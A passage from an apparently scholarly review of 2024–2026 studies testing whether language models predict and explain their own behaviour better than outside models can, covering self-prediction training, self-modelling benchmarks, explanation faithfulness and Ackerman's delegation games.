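Another experiment by Binder and colleagues comes closer to the hidden retraining required to test tracking. They further trained the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour, using 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new training data contained no questions about the model's own behaviour, but the training also changed how the model answered other prompts. On new prompts where its answers had changed, the model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

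The predictions had therefore moved in the right direction, though at least 43% of them matched neither the old behaviour nor the new. The result shows privileged access only if another model could not have predicted the new behaviour as well from the same 1,000 answers. Binder and colleagues think another model's behaviour would be unlikely to shift in the same way. Training a second model on those answers to predict the new behaviour would have been a more direct check.

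Self-simulation could produce this result without the model storing a description of itself. If the model predicts its answer by partly producing it, a change in the answer also changes the prediction. Such a self-assessment would be useful because it could not go out of date as a learned record does.

A model can simulate its own answer without knowing whether it is correct because, as Binder and colleagues point out, correctness depends on a truth the model cannot access directly. They suggest that a model could convert the probability of its simulated answer into a statement of confidence. Like confidence trained on consistency, this confidence would be too high when the model makes the same error every time.

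### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Two studies from August 2026 test models' reports about a wider range of their own behaviour. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) uses "self-modelling" for any accurate report by a model about its behaviour, whatever the report is based on. A model could therefore do well on the paper's benchmark through general knowledge of language models, without a self-model in the stricter sense.

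The benchmark has nine tasks. A model might say whether an edit to a prompt would change its answer, which part of a prompt matters most, or how often its code would contain a certain feature. In one case, the researchers added a misleading statement to a school mathematics problem. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that their answers would stay the same, but GPT-5.5's answer changed in nine out of ten attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro's changed in all ten.

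Another task asks the model how likely it is to answer a question correctly, but normally shows it the correct answer first. The model then only has to judge whether it would give that answer, which makes this a question about its behaviour rather than its competence. Claude Opus 4.7 still misjudged one question from a test of social bias. It put its chance of giving the accepted answer at 60%, but in all five attempts it chose "not enough information" instead.

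To separate knowledge of individual cases from knowledge of averages, Zeng and colleagues subtract the score of a predictor that knows only the model's overall behaviour:

$$\text{skill}=\text{model's score}-\text{score of the average-only predictor}$$

The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147. This is closer to the ceiling than Zeng and colleagues suggest when they describe it as far from 1, because the real ceiling is lower. If edits change a model's answer 5% of the time, always predicting "no change" scores 0.95, so perfect predictions would have a skill of only 0.05. The result shows that models have some ability to predict individual cases, but comparing it with 1 exaggerates how much they are missing.

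Reinforcement learning on these tasks improved the average skill of all three small models tested, on question collections kept out of training. When the researchers had models predict each other, a trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. Between Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, each model was better than the other at predicting how often an edit would change its own answer. Because this advantage appeared in one pair but not another, the improvement from training can't be attributed to privileged access.

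*Would this change your answer?* found no such advantage in either direction. Its questions came from odd behaviour in ordinary use. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When an automated investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30. The model is shown the original conversation and its own reply, and must predict whether such an edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15.

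The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 examples about themselves and the same number about each other. Each model predicted the other about as well as the other predicted itself. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on either model and saw only the conversation, did about as well as the trained models or slightly better. Evidently, a capable reader of the conversation could work out much of what the models had learned.

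This conflicts with work by Belinda Li and colleagues, who found privileged access with the same pair of models on a narrower task, predicting the effect of hints. The researchers offer two explanations. The advantage may be fragile, or a model may have to learn how it generally behaves before it can learn to use any private signal, and learning this would take more data with such varied questions. If the second explanation is right, an advantage should appear with more training. This can be tested, but so far there is no evidence for it.

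### Whose explanation helps more?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reach a more favourable conclusion by a different route. They gave models descriptions of people, such as patients who might have heart disease, and asked for a decision and an explanation. Other models then predicted the decision on a similar case, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removed:

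$$\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors. To test for privileged access, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had made the same decision. In the GPT-5 family, a model's own explanations removed 35.9% of the errors, and the other models' explanations removed 31.7%. The advantage of a model's own explanations ranged from 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 to 4.3 for GPT-5.

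These differences are small in terms of ordinary accuracy. The published ranges suggest that the predictors were right about two-thirds of the time without help, or slightly more, so 4.3 points on this measure equals between 1 and 1.5 points of accuracy. Some of the advantage may also come from the reasoning that models write before deciding. Mayne and colleagues note that Gemma 3 has an advantage even without such reasoning, though its advantage is the smallest of the five.

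Explanations can also mislead. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, contrary to that principle.

A model's explanation could be more useful than a substitute even if the model has not examined its own decision. A learned association between age and heart disease, if strong, may both affect the model's diagnosis and make the model more likely to mention age when explaining it. A model that gives more weight to cholesterol will tend to mention cholesterol. The explanations would then reflect a real difference between the models, even though neither model observed how it decided.

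### Why the results differ

These studies gave the outside model very different amounts of help, and asked for different things.

| Study and task | What the outside model had to go on | Advantage of the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues: a property of a short answer | Thousands of examples of the model's behaviour | 13 to 17 points of accuracy |
| Binder and colleagues: response to hints and challenges | Examples of the model's behaviour | −2 points of accuracy |
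| Zeng and colleagues: how often an edit changes the answer | Training on the same kind of task | Present in one pair of models, absent in another |
| *Would this change your answer?*: whether an edit changes behaviour | The same examples as the model itself | None |
| Mayne and colleagues: explaining a decision | Its own matching decision on one case | 1.7 to 4.3 points of errors removed |

Mayne and colleagues gave the model's self-explanations the easiest comparison to beat. Their outside model had no record of how the other model decided similar cases, and it was explaining its own decision, which happened to be the same. An outside model trained on such a record might have produced a better explanation than the model's own, so their positive result is compatible with the negative ones.

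All of these outsiders received training, so the disagreement between Binder and colleagues and the newer studies needs another explanation. Self-simulation is a plausible one. A model can predict the second letter of a short answer with one brief simulation. To predict the effect of an edit, it would have to simulate long replies to two prompts, repeatedly if the replies vary, and compare them. General knowledge of what influences language models may be more useful for this, and an outsider can have it too. Blandfort and Pawar make a similar distinction between simulating a response to a single prompt and describing one's behaviour across situations.

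Answer length can't fully explain the differing results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which calls the evidence on privileged access mixed, cites a study of whether models' statements about grammar matched the probabilities they gave to sentences. A model's statements matched its own probabilities no better than other models' statements did, even though a judgment takes only one word. One difference is that those models had no training in self-prediction, and Binder's models were also poor at it before they were trained. The models also differed in size. The clearest advantages came from GPT-4, GPT-4o and a model with 70 billion parameters, while the August 2026 comparisons used models with 8 to 20 billion.

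One could test the self-simulation account by training one pair of models to predict the same property, such as whether the final word starts with a vowel, for answers of one word, one sentence and one page. If the models simulate themselves, their advantage at predicting their own answers should shrink as the answers get longer. Ashuach and colleagues found a small private signal of correctness for facts but not for mathematics, which fits this pattern.

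### Answer or delegate

A model could produce predictions and explanations of its own behaviour by imitating similar statements in its training text. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Christopher Ackerman avoids relying on such statements by giving models a choice under rules unlikely to appear in that text, much as psychologists let animals decline a test.

In the Delegate Game, the model first sees 50 questions and which ones a teammate got right. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming for as many correct team answers as possible. Ackerman compared these choices with the model's results on the same questions in a separate test. The questions covered science and general facts, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version.

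A model could do well by delegating whatever looks hard. Ackerman therefore removed statistically what several cues could predict:

- the subject of the question and the type of answer it required
- the difficulty that people had assigned to the science questions
- the length of the question and its share of characters that aren't letters
- for some models, the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would get it right

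Many of the 17 models still chose to answer more often when they had been right before, but few did so on all four sets of questions. The highest partial correlation was about 0.3, so past correctness explained at most about 9% of the variation left after the controls. The highest partial correlation with the spread of the model's answer probabilities was nearly 0.5. These choices may reflect how strongly the model favours one answer more than whether that answer is right.

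The cues often predicted whether a model would delegate a question at least as well as correctness did, and models sometimes used cues to delegate questions they were more likely to get right. Several delegated more of the factual questions that asked for a number, although they were better than average at those. Across all models and question sets, nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation were associated with questions the model was more likely to get right.

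The team's score is a harder test. A model that can't tell which questions it will get right can still match the better member of the team by always answering or always delegating, but to beat that score it has to keep the right questions. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 did so, by 5.4 points on multiple-choice science and 8.6 on short factual answers. The other models may have failed for reasons besides poor self-knowledge. OpenAI's models were generally too reluctant to delegate, and *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the same games, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much. Models also changed nearly 30% of their answers between the separate test and the game, so the separate test was an imperfect measure of what they could do in the game.

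Ackerman checked whether the option to delegate was competing directly with the possible answers, which could produce sensible choices without any self-assessment. When the model first output only its choice of whether to answer or delegate, then saw the question again before answering, the effect was smaller but mostly remained. Most models also relied less on visible signs of difficulty in the game than when asked to rate their confidence.

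### Can the choice still come from the question?

The controls cover only the cues that Ackerman measured, and Ackerman acknowledges that others may remain. Two of the controls also concern difficulty for people, which can differ from difficulty for language models. A question about an obscure enzyme may be too hard for most graduates but easy for a language model, while some puzzles are easy for people and hard for models. A model that delegated whatever language models tend to get wrong could therefore still have a positive score after all the adjustments, even if it had no information about itself.

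Ackerman replies that models from many developers succeed, and that they do equally well on obscure facts, which their developers are unlikely to have prepared them for. Special training on these questions is therefore an unlikely explanation. This is weaker evidence against the possibility that models learned in pretraining which questions tend to be hard, because models from different developers are trained on much of the same text, and obscurity is itself a cue to difficulty. Also controlling for other models' results on each question would remove more of the shared difficulty.

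### A second chance at the same question

Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can predict its own answers. The model receives a multiple-choice question from the earlier test, with a message that its previous answer, which it can't see, was wrong. It must choose a different answer. To succeed, it has to predict the answer it would have given and avoid it.

Models also change answers when the wording around a question changes, so in a control condition the prompt says that the earlier response was lost and asks the model to choose again. If *c* is the share of answers that change, the score is

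$$\frac{c_{\text{wrong}}-c_{\text{lost}}}{1-c_{\text{lost}}}$$

A model that changed 20% of its answers when told the answers were lost and 60% when told they were wrong would score 0.5. The best models scored about 0.5, and newer models generally scored higher than older ones.

A model that doesn't know its earlier answer could still raise its score by guessing, picking an implausible option or making its choices more random. Ackerman tested for each of these strategies, and none explained the higher scores of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on either set of questions. When these models changed an answer, they usually chose the option they had ranked second. In the interim report, GPT-4.1 did this in 57% of changes on science questions and 71% on factual ones, compared with the 33% expected from a random choice among the three remaining options.

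In the experiment, models changed their answers more often when they had been less sure of them, which fits poorly with the idea that they were accurately simulating themselves. A model that did so should find it easiest to avoid an answer it had been sure of, because it would arrive at the same answer again. Being told that the first answer was wrong may simply have led models to switch when another answer had been almost as likely.

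A model could also use a question-side cue in the game. Many models choose the same option on a given question, so a model could avoid its old answer by avoiding the option that any model would be likely to choose. Researchers could test for this with questions on which two models originally chose different options. If each model avoided its own earlier choice more than the other's, a shared estimate of which option models are likely to choose could not explain the difference.
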